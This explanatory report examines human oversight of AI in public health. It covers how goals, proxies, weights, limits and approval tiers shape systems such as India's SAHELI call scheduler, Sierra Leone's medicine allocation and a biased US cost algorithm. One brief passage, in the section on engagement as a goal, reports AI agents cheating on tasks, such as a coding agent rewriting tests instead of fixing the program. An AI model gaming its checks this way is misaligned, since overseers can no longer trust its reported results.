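# Human oversight of AI decisions in public health: setting goals, ethical review and the power to override

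## What does AI decide in public health, and what does it mean for people to stay in control?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in public health means that people monitor an AI system and can change or stop what it does. Health ministries, charities and health promotion programmes use these systems to decide whom to phone, where to send medicines, what to tell people and where to look for disease. *Recommendations on the use of artificial intelligence in health promotion* (Smith, Arena and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways for people to keep control: setting the system's goals and limits, providing ethical oversight, and keeping the ability to override it.

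Health promotion, in the World Health Organization (WHO) definition that Smith and colleagues adopt, is the process of "enabling people to increase control over, and to improve, their health". It includes social and environmental measures against the root causes of illness as well as advice to individuals. Professionals therefore need control over AI systems, but the public should also gain control over its own health. A health department could have perfect control of its system and still use it to steer residents who had no say. Groene, Milbeck and colleagues (2026) warn of a related risk in *What are the Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for health promoting hospitals. They argue that a narrow use of AI for individual risk prediction and behavioural nudging may push health promotion back towards a medical model centred on the individual, and that AI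 cannot replace the trust and dialogue on which the work depends.

### The kinds of decision

A well-documented case of AI choosing whom to contact comes from India. ARMMAN, a non-profit, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages of a minute or two, and about 22% of the women drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but there are far more mothers than staff can call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that drew up the weekly call list from April 2022 to the summer of 2025 and reached more than 350,000 mothers.

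SAHELI counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A model trained on past listening records uses her registration details (age, education, income bracket, phone ownership and so on) to estimate how likely she is to move between engaged and not engaged, with and without a live call. The system then computes a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest hypothetical reward for not calling her that would make a planner indifferent between calling and not calling. A high score means that a call should make a large difference. Staff call as many of the highest-scoring mothers as they can. The list ranks mothers by the expected effect of a call, not by need, so a mother who would stop listening even if called scores low.

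In a seven-week study of 23,003 mothers, this method cut the cumulative loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no live calls. Calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5.2%, which was not statistically significant.

Sierra Leone uses AI to allocate free medicines for pregnant women and young children, which its National Medical Supplies Agency distributes to clinics once a quarter. Agency officials estimated that about 42% of clinic requests had gone unfilled, partly because some clinics had surpluses while others ran out. The system described in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) forecasts demand for each product at each clinic, then divides the national stock to minimise the expected shortfall. The agency tried it in five randomly chosen districts in 2023, and consumption of the allocated products rose by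 an estimated 19%. The government then extended the system to every public clinic, covering an estimated two million women and children under five. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi and Xiong, 2026) presents a method for deciding which rural health posts to upgrade first, a slower kind of allocation decision. The method adjusts a computed plan based on written guidance from experts.

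AI can tailor the timing of a message as well as its wording. *Learning to Call* (2025) reports a field trial in two districts of Odisha, India, in which an algorithm learned when each mother was likely to pick up the phone. It scheduled calls for 6,490 women, while 6,416 others were called on the programme's existing retry schedule. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes 12 weeks of personalised prompts to 84,764 users of a health app, who walked 6.17% more steps a day than users without prompts. The system sent 1.12 million prompts, or more than 13,000 a day, far too many for staff to read one by one before they went out.

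Chatbots that answer the public's questions have drawn the most attention. The United States government launched one at America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines and found both right and wrong answers. A day after the launch, the chatbot stopped answering some political questions that it had answered before. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The episode did not concern health, but it shows that a public chatbot's answers can change quickly without users learning who changed them or why. In Kenya, a smaller service uses a chatbot to handle basic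 questions from pregnant women and new mothers and connect them with a medical professional if needed, according to WFSU News' *How a chatbot helps expectant moms in Kenya get answers about pregnancy* (2026).

It is uncertain whether chatbots do better than leaflets. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) reported that a chatbot for parents raised uptake of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) reports that a chatbot in a later trial made hesitant parents more willing to vaccinate, but no more so than standard written materials did. These results do not contradict each other, because the later trial used a harder comparison and measured willingness, which is a weaker outcome than vaccination.

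The main international example in surveillance is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-led system that scans public information for signs of outbreaks in near real time. The EIOS initiative launched a version with built-in AI in Berlin on 13 October 2025. More than 110 WHO member states use EIOS, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. Such a tool influences what analysts investigate, because they are less likely to look into a cluster of cases that it has not flagged.

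Screening is closest to ordinary medicine. ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the British health service, recommended CaRi-Heart, an AI tool that identifies raised heart attack risk up to ten years ahead. Each result concerns one patient, but the recommendation applies across the health service.

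It is hard to say how common any of this is in daily practice. *AI-Enabled Digital Health Promotion and Prevention* (Carrilho, 2026) mapped 6,328 journal articles on the subject. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison and Evans, 2026) screened 5,400 records, excluding outbreaks, and found only eight accounts of tools that public health professionals in high-income countries had actually used. Three concerned chatbots, two symptom checkers, two evidence synthesis and one forecasting demand for services. Health promotion studies also tend to focus on products for individuals. Most of the 22 reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* (Yousefi, Naye and colleagues, 2025) tested mobile apps, mainly for diet, smoking and exercise. The detailed evidence on AI that distributes scarce help across a population comes largely from a few programmes,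 such as those in India and Sierra Leone.

### How these decisions differ from one at the bedside

When a computer gives a doctor a wrong suggestion, the doctor can usually check it by examining the patient. The patient can also object, and may come back if the treatment fails. Most of these checks are missing when a programme applies one rule to a whole population.

If the rule behind the call list in India undervalued calls to, say, mothers who share a phone, it would do so for all of them, every week. The health workers would be unlikely to notice, because they see only the names on the list. In one of ARMMAN's trials, only about 35% of the mothers in the group served by the algorithm received a live call. The others heard recordings and had no professional to report a problem to.

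Harm from such a rule tends to appear in statistics before it appears in case notes. Sierra Leone's data system records the medicines patients receive, but not when patients leave a clinic without the medicine they need. Chung and colleagues therefore could not observe unmet need directly and had to infer it from differences in consumption between districts. If the algorithm sent too little to one clinic, staff there would see a shortage like any other.

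Successes are just as hard to identify. Verma and colleagues tested whether SAHELI's calls changed what mothers did, using interviewers who did not know which group each mother had been in. They completed 1,554 interviews, about half of those they attempted. Mothers on the call list scored 0.306 on a question about still taking calcium after the birth, against 0.244 for similar mothers who got no call. That is roughly six more in every hundred, but nobody can tell which six mothers they were. Verma and colleagues also list the result for iron tablets among the significant improvements, but its p-value of 0.098 misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

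The contrast has exceptions, since clinical guidelines are also rules that affect thousands of people, and a heart-risk score is as much a bedside tool as a public health one. It still affects what oversight has to do, because correcting one entry on a call list helps one mother but leaves the rule unchanged. Carrilho argues that no uniform standard of governance will fit, because tools for individuals raise questions of autonomy and privacy, tools for organisations call for professional oversight, and population-level tools depend on equity and public trust.

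### The HL-PIVOT recommendations

Smith and colleagues wrote as members of HL-PIVOT, the Healthy Living for Pandemic Event Protection network, with contributors from countries including Canada, Great Britain, Italy, Kenya and the United States. They agreed on a scope and a definition of health promotion, then considered five questions: what the relationship between people and AI should be, how people can trust AI, how to align it with human values, how to use data ethically, and how to control it. They also wrote four hypothetical scenarios to prompt reflection. This work led to 11 recommendations, which they offer for voluntary use and expect others to revise.

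To control AI, they propose that people set its goals and limits, provide ethical oversight, and keep the power to override its decisions. Four of the recommendations address these controls most directly.

- Recommendation 3: AI should normally help people make better decisions. Where a system has autonomy instead, someone should record a clear justification.
- Recommendation 6: if there are good reasons to block certain answers, the algorithm needs an exclusion criterion that keeps it from recommending them.
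- Recommendation 7: an AI that makes a recommendation affecting the health of a person or a community should also produce a rationale for it.
- Recommendation 11: serious incidents should go to the relevant regulatory authority.

Recommendations 6 and 7 came from the first scenario, which is set five years in the future. A health professional works with the underserved community of a deprived town. Heart disease, obesity and type 2 diabetes are common, the housing is poor, there is racist violence, and the main employer is about to close. A philanthropist pays for a state-of-the-art AI. For six months it gathers every resident's health, education, employment and legal records, tracks their activity through their devices, estimates their diet from their shopping, and processes every published study on behaviour change. It then produces a clear and concise plan, but the professional disagrees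 with it and cannot understand how the AI arrived at it.

Smith and colleagues ask whether the professional's experience or the machine should prevail, or whether both should wait until residents have helped to write the plan, but they leave the question open. They also see a paradox in rejecting the system for being opaque, because such a system is meant to analyse what people cannot, and accepting only what a person can follow would limit it to human intelligence. Recommendation 7 only partly resolves this, because the rationale a system writes for its plan may not describe the computation that produced the plan.

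Smith and colleagues name three means of control but do not show that any of them works. They ran no experiment, studied no deployed system, and cite no evidence in the sentence that lists the three means. Their wording is cautious. They write "we may achieve this" after asking whether people can truly control AI at all. This is a fair way to open a debate, which is all they claim to do. A health department that adopted all three means based on the paper would still not know whether its staff could recognise a bad plan, or would act if they did.

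### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three common terms describe people's role in an automated decision. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can intervene. People in command decide whether and how to use the system, including what it is for and when to withdraw it.

One programme can involve more than one of these positions. In Sierra Leone, managers and district pharmacists were in the loop because they reviewed the allocations before finalising them. The national government was in command when it chose to extend the system to the whole country. SAHELI's list went automatically to the health workers' mobile app, so the workers decided how to talk to a mother but not which mother to call. Supervisors of such a system are at most on the loop.

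The terms describe a person's position but not what the person can do from it. Planners in Sierra Leone had full authority to override the system, yet their shipments matched its proposals almost exactly, with an overlap of between 0.89 and 1, where 1 is identical. Under the earlier spreadsheet, district pharmacists had often made large changes by hand. The close match may mean that the new proposals were better, as the rise in consumption suggests, or it may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. The overlap score cannot distinguish between the two. Under theories of meaningful human control, a person's position is not enough, and the system's behaviour should follow human reasons and be traceable to people who understand it and answer for it.

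The professional in the town is in the loop, because the plan waits for their decision, but they could not meet that stronger demand without understanding how the AI arrived at the plan. It is less clear who is in command. The philanthropist pays, and the professional asked for the system. The residents, whose records it uses, have had no part in the decision in the scenario as described.

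## Who sets the system's goal, and what happens when the goal is wrong?

The task in the HL-PIVOT scenario is to improve the health of a deprived town. An aim like this is too vague for a computer to act on, so someone has to turn it into an objective, a quantity for the system to raise or lower.

Designers begin with an outcome, such as fewer heart attacks, longer lives or less loneliness. Many outcomes are slow or expensive to measure, so designers often measure a proxy instead, such as hospital admissions or health spending. They also decide whose health counts, over what period, and how much weight to give fairness between groups. These decisions affect who gets help. If a system counted only results within a year, it would favour medication reviews over repairs to damp housing, even if the repairs prevented more illness in the long run.

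### From an aim to a formula

Most systems that share out scarce help solve some version of one problem: choose the actions with the greatest total expected benefit that the budget allows. In symbols:

maximise Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢ · γᵗ · E[Yᵢₜ]

subject to Σᵢ cᵢ · aᵢₜ ≤ B in each period t

Here aᵢₜ is 1 if the system selects person i in period t and 0 if it does not. E[Yᵢₜ] is the benefit expected for that person, given the actions chosen. A computer can find the solution, but the quantities in the formula all involve value judgements.

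| Part of the formula | Meaning | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Yᵢₜ | Benefit to person i in period t | Which outcome matters, and which proxy stands in for it |
| i | The people included in the sum | Whose health counts at all |
| t and γ | The periods included, and the discount on later ones | How much a benefit in ten years is worth today |
| wᵢ | The weight on person i | Whether help for the worst-off counts for more |
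| cᵢ and B | The cost of helping person i, and the budget | Whether one person who is hard to reach should give way to two who are easy to reach |

A designer who leaves out the weights in effect sets them all to 1. An extra healthy year then counts the same whether it goes to someone who already has many or someone who has few. Carter (2014), in *Health promotion*, criticises this approach, which she sums up as "maximise aggregated health for the available budget". She argues that it favours programmes aimed at individuals, because their results are easy to count and add up, and that it often leaves burdens and harms unmeasured. The formula above has no term for burdens, so a designer who cared about them would have to add one.

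### A small gap in care, a large gap in visits

Suppose a town can afford 100 home visits for 1,000 people. Half the people are in group A and half are in group B, and in each group need is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the town ranks people by need, everyone above 90 gets a visit, 50 people from each group.

Suppose the town has no measure of need and ranks people by past health spending instead. Spending in group A matches need, but people in group B receive 15% less care for the same need, perhaps because they live further from a clinic. Someone in group B with a need of 90 has a spending score of 76.5. With 100 places to fill, the cut-off is a score of about 82.7. About 86 people in group A have a need above 82.7 and get a visit. A person in group B must have a need above 97.3 (82.7 ÷ 0.85) to reach the same score, and only about 14 people do.

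A 15% gap in care leads to a sixfold gap in visits because only people at the top of the ranking get visits. Near that cutoff, a modest change in scores moves a large share of people across it. About 36 people in group B with needs between 90 and 97.3 lose their visits to people in group A with needs between 82.7 and 90.

A reviewer who checked the visits one at a time would find no fault, since everyone on the list has high need. Checking the overall average would help little, because it falls only from 95 to about 92 among the people visited. To find the problem, someone has to compare the two groups using a measure of need that does not depend on spending.

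### Spending as a stand-in for sickness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

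The algorithm predicted each patient's health spending without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

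Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers estimated that this share would rise to 46.5% if sicker Black patients below the cutoff replaced healthier white patients above it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. They based this estimate on the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no algorithm has in advance.

In a more practical test, researchers trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. However, the group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by total cost. Whether this lower share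 is a drawback depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or treat illness.

The doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

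The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it did not measure any change in who received care. The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version.

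A rule can go wrong in this way without machine learning. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a points formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of covid vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians made the list, although many of them treated covid patients. According to *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors* (Guo and Hao, 2020) in MIT Technology Review, the formula gave points for age and for infection rates in a person's job and department. Residents were mostly young, and they had no fixed location to enter because they rotated between departments. The goal of protecting the staff most at risk was sound, but the proxies for risk did not suit staff who rotated.

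The residents protested, and Stanford apologised and promised a new plan. Because the residents worked together and compared notes, they could see within days that almost all of them had been left out. The patients in the American hospital study didn't know one another, so they couldn't notice a pattern this way.

### Choosing whom to call in India

SAHELI, the system that the Indian charity ARMMAN used to schedule calls to mothers, shows how a goal works when decisions recur every week. It modelled the scheduling as a restless multi-armed bandit problem. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler with few coins must choose which of many slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. The problem is "restless" when the machines change even if nobody plays them, as mothers start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls.

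Each mother is an arm, and each week counts as 1 if she is engaged and 0 if she is not. In the formula above, the benefit is a week of listening, every mother has the same weight, and the budget is the number of calls staff can make.

Suppose one mother has a 20% chance of listening next week without a call and a 60% chance with one. Another has a 5% chance without a call and a 10% chance with one. The second mother is less likely to listen, but a call raises her chances by only 5 percentage points, compared with 40 for the first mother, so the first mother gets the call. The actual priority score also accounts for later weeks.

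Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) ran the seven-week study of 23,003 mothers described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. They had little data on the effect of calls, since each mother had received few or none. They therefore sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and estimated the effect for each cluster. In one group, staff made about 225 calls a week to mothers the bandit chose. A second group received the same number of calls in rotation. A third received no extra calls, although mothers in every group could request one.

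The 32% reduction in lost engagement, compared with no extra calls, was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The comparison with rotation is a better test of the algorithm, because both groups received the same number of calls. There the reduction was 28.3% (p = 0.098), which Verma and colleagues count as significant only by using a looser threshold of 0.1.

A later trial addressed a mismatch between the programme's goal and the model's training goal. The original model learned to predict listening as accurately as possible, but accurate predictions are useful only if they lead to better choices about whom to call. The researchers instead used decision-focused learning, training a model to maximise the engagement that its call lists would produce, as estimated from past records. They tested it on 9,000 mothers in three equal groups, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks.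 The new method cut lost engagement by 31%, compared with 10% for the older approach. An earlier version of the older approach had achieved 32% in the first trial, so the result of any single trial should be read with caution. ARMMAN adopted the new method.

### Is engagement the right goal?

Engagement is a convenient proxy because the phone system records it automatically every week. Earlier research cited in *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) also linked regular listening to better knowledge and health among mothers and babies. But listening to 30 seconds of one message does not show that a mother understood the advice, could get the tablets or needed a call more than someone else did.

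Dasgupta and colleagues tested the link in a trial with 34,453 registered mothers, which produced the small gain in calcium use. For the first two of its three cohorts, they report 22 comparisons from a survey of knowledge and behaviour. Two had p-values below 0.05, one for whether a mother was still taking calcium after the birth (0.041) and one for her baby's weight (0.008). Even if the calls had no effect, about one of the 22 would fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni method, a standard correction for multiple tests, would require a p-value of about 0.002, which neither result meets. The third cohort, with 12,582 registered mothers, showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its higher level of listening from the start.

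The birth-weight question is a doubtful proxy for mothers' knowledge. The researchers treat a higher score as a sign that mothers knew their baby's weight, but the answers they list as correct are "It was 2.5" and "It was more than 2.5", presumably in kilograms. A mother who accurately remembered a baby of 2.3 kg would apparently get no credit. About 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight, so the difference in scores may reflect how heavy the babies were, or chance, rather than what the mothers knew.

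A difference between the groups may also have made the calls look more effective than they were. The survey of the treatment group covered only mothers who had answered the live call, 3,469 of the 4,495 selected. The control group was not filtered this way, so it could include mothers who would never have picked up. The researchers matched the groups on their priority scores, but this may not have removed the difference.

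Verma and colleagues conclude that the research confirmed a direct link from engagement to better health behaviour. The data support only the weaker claim that the calls increase listening and may slightly improve a few behaviours. Engagement is a reasonable goal for deciding whom to call this week, but it is not enough to show that the programme improves health.

Total engagement also does not show who benefits. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, which it treats as particularly sensitive. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that researchers worked with public health and field experts to test for fairness using education and income as signs of disadvantage. Not collecting the more sensitive data protects mothers' privacy but prevents a direct check on whether the system favours some castes. The American cost algorithm did not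 use race either, and researchers could detect its bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

A badly chosen goal is riskier when an AI agent chooses its own steps, because current agents sometimes cheat to satisfy the literal wording of a task. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

### Stating priorities in ordinary language

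Even when planners know they want a different goal, changing it can be hard. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes a laborious process of manual tuning, repeated simulation and expert help, which has to start again when priorities shift. For example, ARMMAN may want to favour a disadvantaged group when it enters a new region, but a health worker who knows that group well is unlikely to know how to write the code for the new goal.

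*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets planners state a priority in a sentence. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the sentence and a list of the information the charity holds about mothers. It writes several candidate reward functions, short pieces of code that determine how much each mother's engagement counts. A simulation then estimates who would benefit under each candidate, by age, income and education. The language model picks the candidate that seems to fit the request best and uses it as an example when writing the next round of candidates.

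Behari and colleagues tested the method on 16 requests in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. On their scale, 0 is the performance of random calls and 1 is the performance of a reward function that people had written for that request. The method scored 0.93 on average, while the original goal, which gives every mother equal weight, scored 0.57. They tested only requests in English and did not use the method for real calls.

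Vague requests caused trouble. One request concerned "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant women who used a husband's or family member's phone. In a published example, the language model's first attempt to interpret this request also favoured women who could not read or who took calls in the evening. Its revised attempt favoured only women who both used a husband's phone and had ties to certain organisations.

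A clear request can still leave open how much priority a group should get. For a request to favour the oldest mothers, the version written by people counted those mothers' engagement 21 times as much as other mothers'. In the published example, the language model's final version counted it only 1.2 times as much. Both versions favour the oldest mothers, but they would lead to very different call lists.

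A planner's requests can also conflict. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) consider planners who want to favour both older mothers and mothers with low incomes. In their method, a language model still writes the candidates, but a separate step scores each one for each group and picks a winner using a rule the planner selects. The invented numbers below show how much the rule matters.

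| Candidate | Gain for older mothers | Gain for low-income mothers | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

A utilitarian rule selects A, which has the largest sum. The Nash rule selects B, which has the largest product. An egalitarian rule selects C, which has the largest gain for the group that gains least. No calculation can show which rule is right, but the method at least requires a person to choose one openly.

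Changing a goal can harm groups that nobody mentioned. In one simulation, a request to favour low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated mothers. Planners can ask the system to leave the distribution among other groups unchanged. In tests of the method, adding this request cut a measure of unintended shifts from 0.316 to 0.099 without reducing the gains for the favoured groups. When the researchers added it to the earlier method, which leaves the final choice to the language model, unintended shifts barely fell and the favoured groups no longer gained. These tests used partly synthetic data because ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate their effects reliably.

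*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) describes a newer method that keeps the original goal and adds the stated preference as a bonus. In the paper's illustration, one round of adjustment lowers the total benefit from 82.4 to 80.7 but raises coverage from 22.0% to 27.5%. A language model then compares the two rounds and adjusts the bonus again. Xiong and Tambe see an advantage in planners not having to set a numerical weight between the two goals. But the final call list still reflects some weight, which comes from the language model's adjustments. Planners can judge that weight only if someone shows them the trade-off, in this case a loss of 1.7 points of benefit for a gain of 5.5 percentage points of coverage.

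### Who should choose?

These methods could allow many more people to change a system's goal, so it matters who has that right. Health professionals have a strong claim to the technical decisions, because they know which measures are reliable and what a programme can realistically change. ARMMAN's staff, for example, discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change, and the researchers limited each woman in the 34,453-mother trial to one call. But professionals also have their own interests. Carter gives the example of a practitioner whose employer judges her partly on participation rates, which gives her a reason to pressure unwilling workers to join a health programme. Their expertise also did not prevent the mistake at Stanford.

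Deciding how much more a poor resident's health should count than a rich resident's is a political choice, like setting a tax rate. Elected bodies have the public authority to make it, and voters can remove them if they dislike the result. However, elections offer weak protection to groups with few votes. Carter describes cuts in Queensland, Australia, in 2012 that ended programmes for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, prisoners, people with disabilities and homeless young people. Elected councillors are also unlikely to examine details such as what counts as "engaged" in a phone programme, though these can decide who gets help.

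Residents know what matters to them, and it may not be what a health department measures. Carter points out that someone may care more about being homeless, unemployed or lonely than about how many vegetables they eat. Health promotion also aims to give people more control over their health, which is hard to reconcile with choosing health goals for them. The main objections to community control are practical. It takes time, the people who come to meetings may not represent those who stay away, and a majority of residents can neglect a minority just as a council can.

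There is little evidence on whether participation leads to better goals. In an earlier study by Carter and others, health promotion practitioners in New South Wales considered the way things were done as important as the results, but their view is not evidence of what works. *WeBuildAI* (2019) is a more direct test, though from outside health. Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that passes donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. The paper reported improvements in both the fairness of the process and the distribution of food, but it covered a single project and did not measure effects on health.

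Different people could make different decisions in the formula. An elected body could set the budget and the weights between groups. Residents could choose the outcomes and say which burdens they would not accept, while professionals could look for a proxy for those outcomes and test whether it works. Each decision would then rest with the people best placed to make it, but the process would be slower than leaving everything to the designers.

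Carter also cites four conditions that the scholars Norman Daniels and James Sabin set for a just public decision. The reasons must be public, the people affected must be able to agree that the reasons are relevant, the decision must be open to change, and someone must enforce these conditions. Publishing a system's objective in plain language, including its proxy and weights, would help meet the first condition. Many patients scored by the American cost algorithm did not know it was being used, so they could hardly object to its use of spending as a measure of sickness.

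## How can limits be placed on what a system may do?

A health department can give a system a good goal and still get unacceptable behaviour. The AI in the HL-PIVOT scenario has a reasonable task, but it uses the legal and shopping records of the town's residents to carry it out. A better objective would not stop this, because more data helps with almost any objective. The town also needs limits, which are rules fixed in advance about what a system may do to achieve its objective.

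### What a limit can cover

The town could also limit which data the system uses, for example by allowing health records but not legal ones. Leaving data out protects privacy but does not guarantee fairness, as the American cost algorithm showed.

Some projects restrict a system to a short list of actions. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages tooth-brushing, decides twice a day whether to send a prompt and chooses the wording from a set of prewritten messages. This prevents it from making up medical advice, though it could still send people too many prompts or too few.

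A chatbot needs limits on its answers, and the exclusion criterion in recommendation 6 of Smith and colleagues is meant to set them. A vaccination chatbot, for example, might refuse to recommend a dose of medicine for a child and refer the parent to a pharmacist. Simple filters are bad at enforcing such limits. A filter that blocked the word "overdose" would miss a dangerous question worded differently, and might turn away a parent whose child had just swallowed tablets.

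Caps restrict the number of messages or the money spent. A cap for a whole programme does not protect individuals. If staff can make 300 calls a week, the same woman could receive one every week unless there is also a cap per person. ARMMAN's largest trial, for example, limited each woman to one live call.

A minimum level of service protects groups that the objective undervalues. In the earlier example of 100 home visits, ranking people by past spending left group B with about 14. Suppose the town reserves at least 40 visits for group B. Visits then go to people with needs above 88 in group A and above 92 in group B. The average need of those visited rises from about 92 to 94.8, close to the 95 it would reach with a perfect measure of need. The town gets most of the benefit of better data without having that data, but someone has to suspect that the ranking undervalues group B and decide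 how many visits to reserve.

Finally, a system can pass a case to a person when its confidence falls below a set level. A maternal health chatbot could answer only when it was at least 95% sure that it had understood the question, and otherwise pass the woman to a nurse. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) recommends such deferral for AI agents in kidney care. Deferral works only if the stated confidence is accurate, because an overconfident system will fail to pass on some of the cases that most need a person.

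### Penalties and hard constraints

Designers can write a limit into a system in two ways. A penalty subtracts something from the objective when the system does what they want to discourage:

maximise benefit − λ × burden

A hard constraint rules out some choices altogether:

maximise benefit, subject to burden ≤ L

Suppose a programme sets a limit of three messages per person a week. If a fourth message carries a penalty of 5 points, the system will still send it whenever the predicted gain is more than 5 points. Under a hard constraint, the system will not send a fourth message, however large the predicted gain.

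The difference matters most when the system is wrong. If it overestimates the benefit of messages, the penalty becomes easier to outweigh, so the safeguard weakens just when people need it. The hard constraint doesn't depend on that estimate.

Thongprayoon and colleagues propose hard constraints for clinical agents built on language models, whose output can vary unpredictably. In one example, separate code forbids a potassium prescription for any patient whose blood potassium exceeds 5.5 milliequivalents per litre, and the model cannot override it. Such a rule depends on the quality of its data. If the latest blood result is missing, the code may have no value to check.

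Hard constraints can also conflict. If the minimum services promised to every group cost more than the budget, no plan satisfies all the rules, and planners should decide beforehand which rule to relax. Hard constraints also handle minor burdens poorly. A strict limit of three messages, for example, rules out a fourth that may be worth a little annoyance. A penalty works better for burdens that planners are willing to trade for a benefit, which leaves hard constraints for actions that no expected benefit would justify.

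### Approval before action

A service can also require a person's approval before a system takes certain actions. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, a 2026 review by Pan, Huang and colleagues, suggests that services define three levels of response before launch. Thongprayoon and colleagues set out a similar scheme for kidney care.

| Tier | Exercise advice | Kidney care |
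|---|---|---|
| Release automatically | General wellness advice, with its sources and a disclaimer | Spotting missing tests, drafting documents |
| Confirm first | Advice that affects rehabilitation | Proposed changes to medication, further tests |
| Escalate | Worsening symptoms, which trigger a consultation, a referral or a pause | Starting drugs that suppress the immune system, where the clinician decides |

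Pan and colleagues consider advice relevant to safety if it sets an individual's dose or rate of progress, if it concerns a risky condition or rehabilitation, or if the person is likely to act on it before any professional sees it. The last is common in public health, where messages go straight to people's phones. Their example is an older adult with high blood pressure who uses a strength-training app. If the day's reading is above the service's threshold, the app should offer a gentler session, explain why, and direct the user to clinical review if they have warning symptoms.

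There is no evidence that either scheme works. Pan and colleagues drew theirs from 37 sources and describe it as untested, and the kidney-care scheme is a conceptual proposal from clinical medicine. One likely difficulty is staff time. The step-count app described earlier sent more than 13,000 prompts a day. If only 2% needed confirmation, staff would have to check about 260 a day, which would take almost nine hours at two minutes each.

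The method used to sort cases into tiers also matters. A model that misses a warning sign when writing advice may miss it again when assessing whether the advice needs review. Triggering review when a blood pressure reading exceeds a fixed number is safer because it does not rely on the model's judgement.

### Oralytics: limits in a working system

Oralytics shows how several of these limits work together. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes its pilot with 10 people. The main trial followed, running from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days, so the algorithm had 140 decisions to make per person.

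The algorithm's goal is a score called the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined it as follows:

Q = min(B − P, 180)

R = Q − C

B is the number of seconds spent brushing, and P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds of brushing. The quality score Q stops rising at 180, so the algorithm gains nothing by encouraging people to brush for longer than that.

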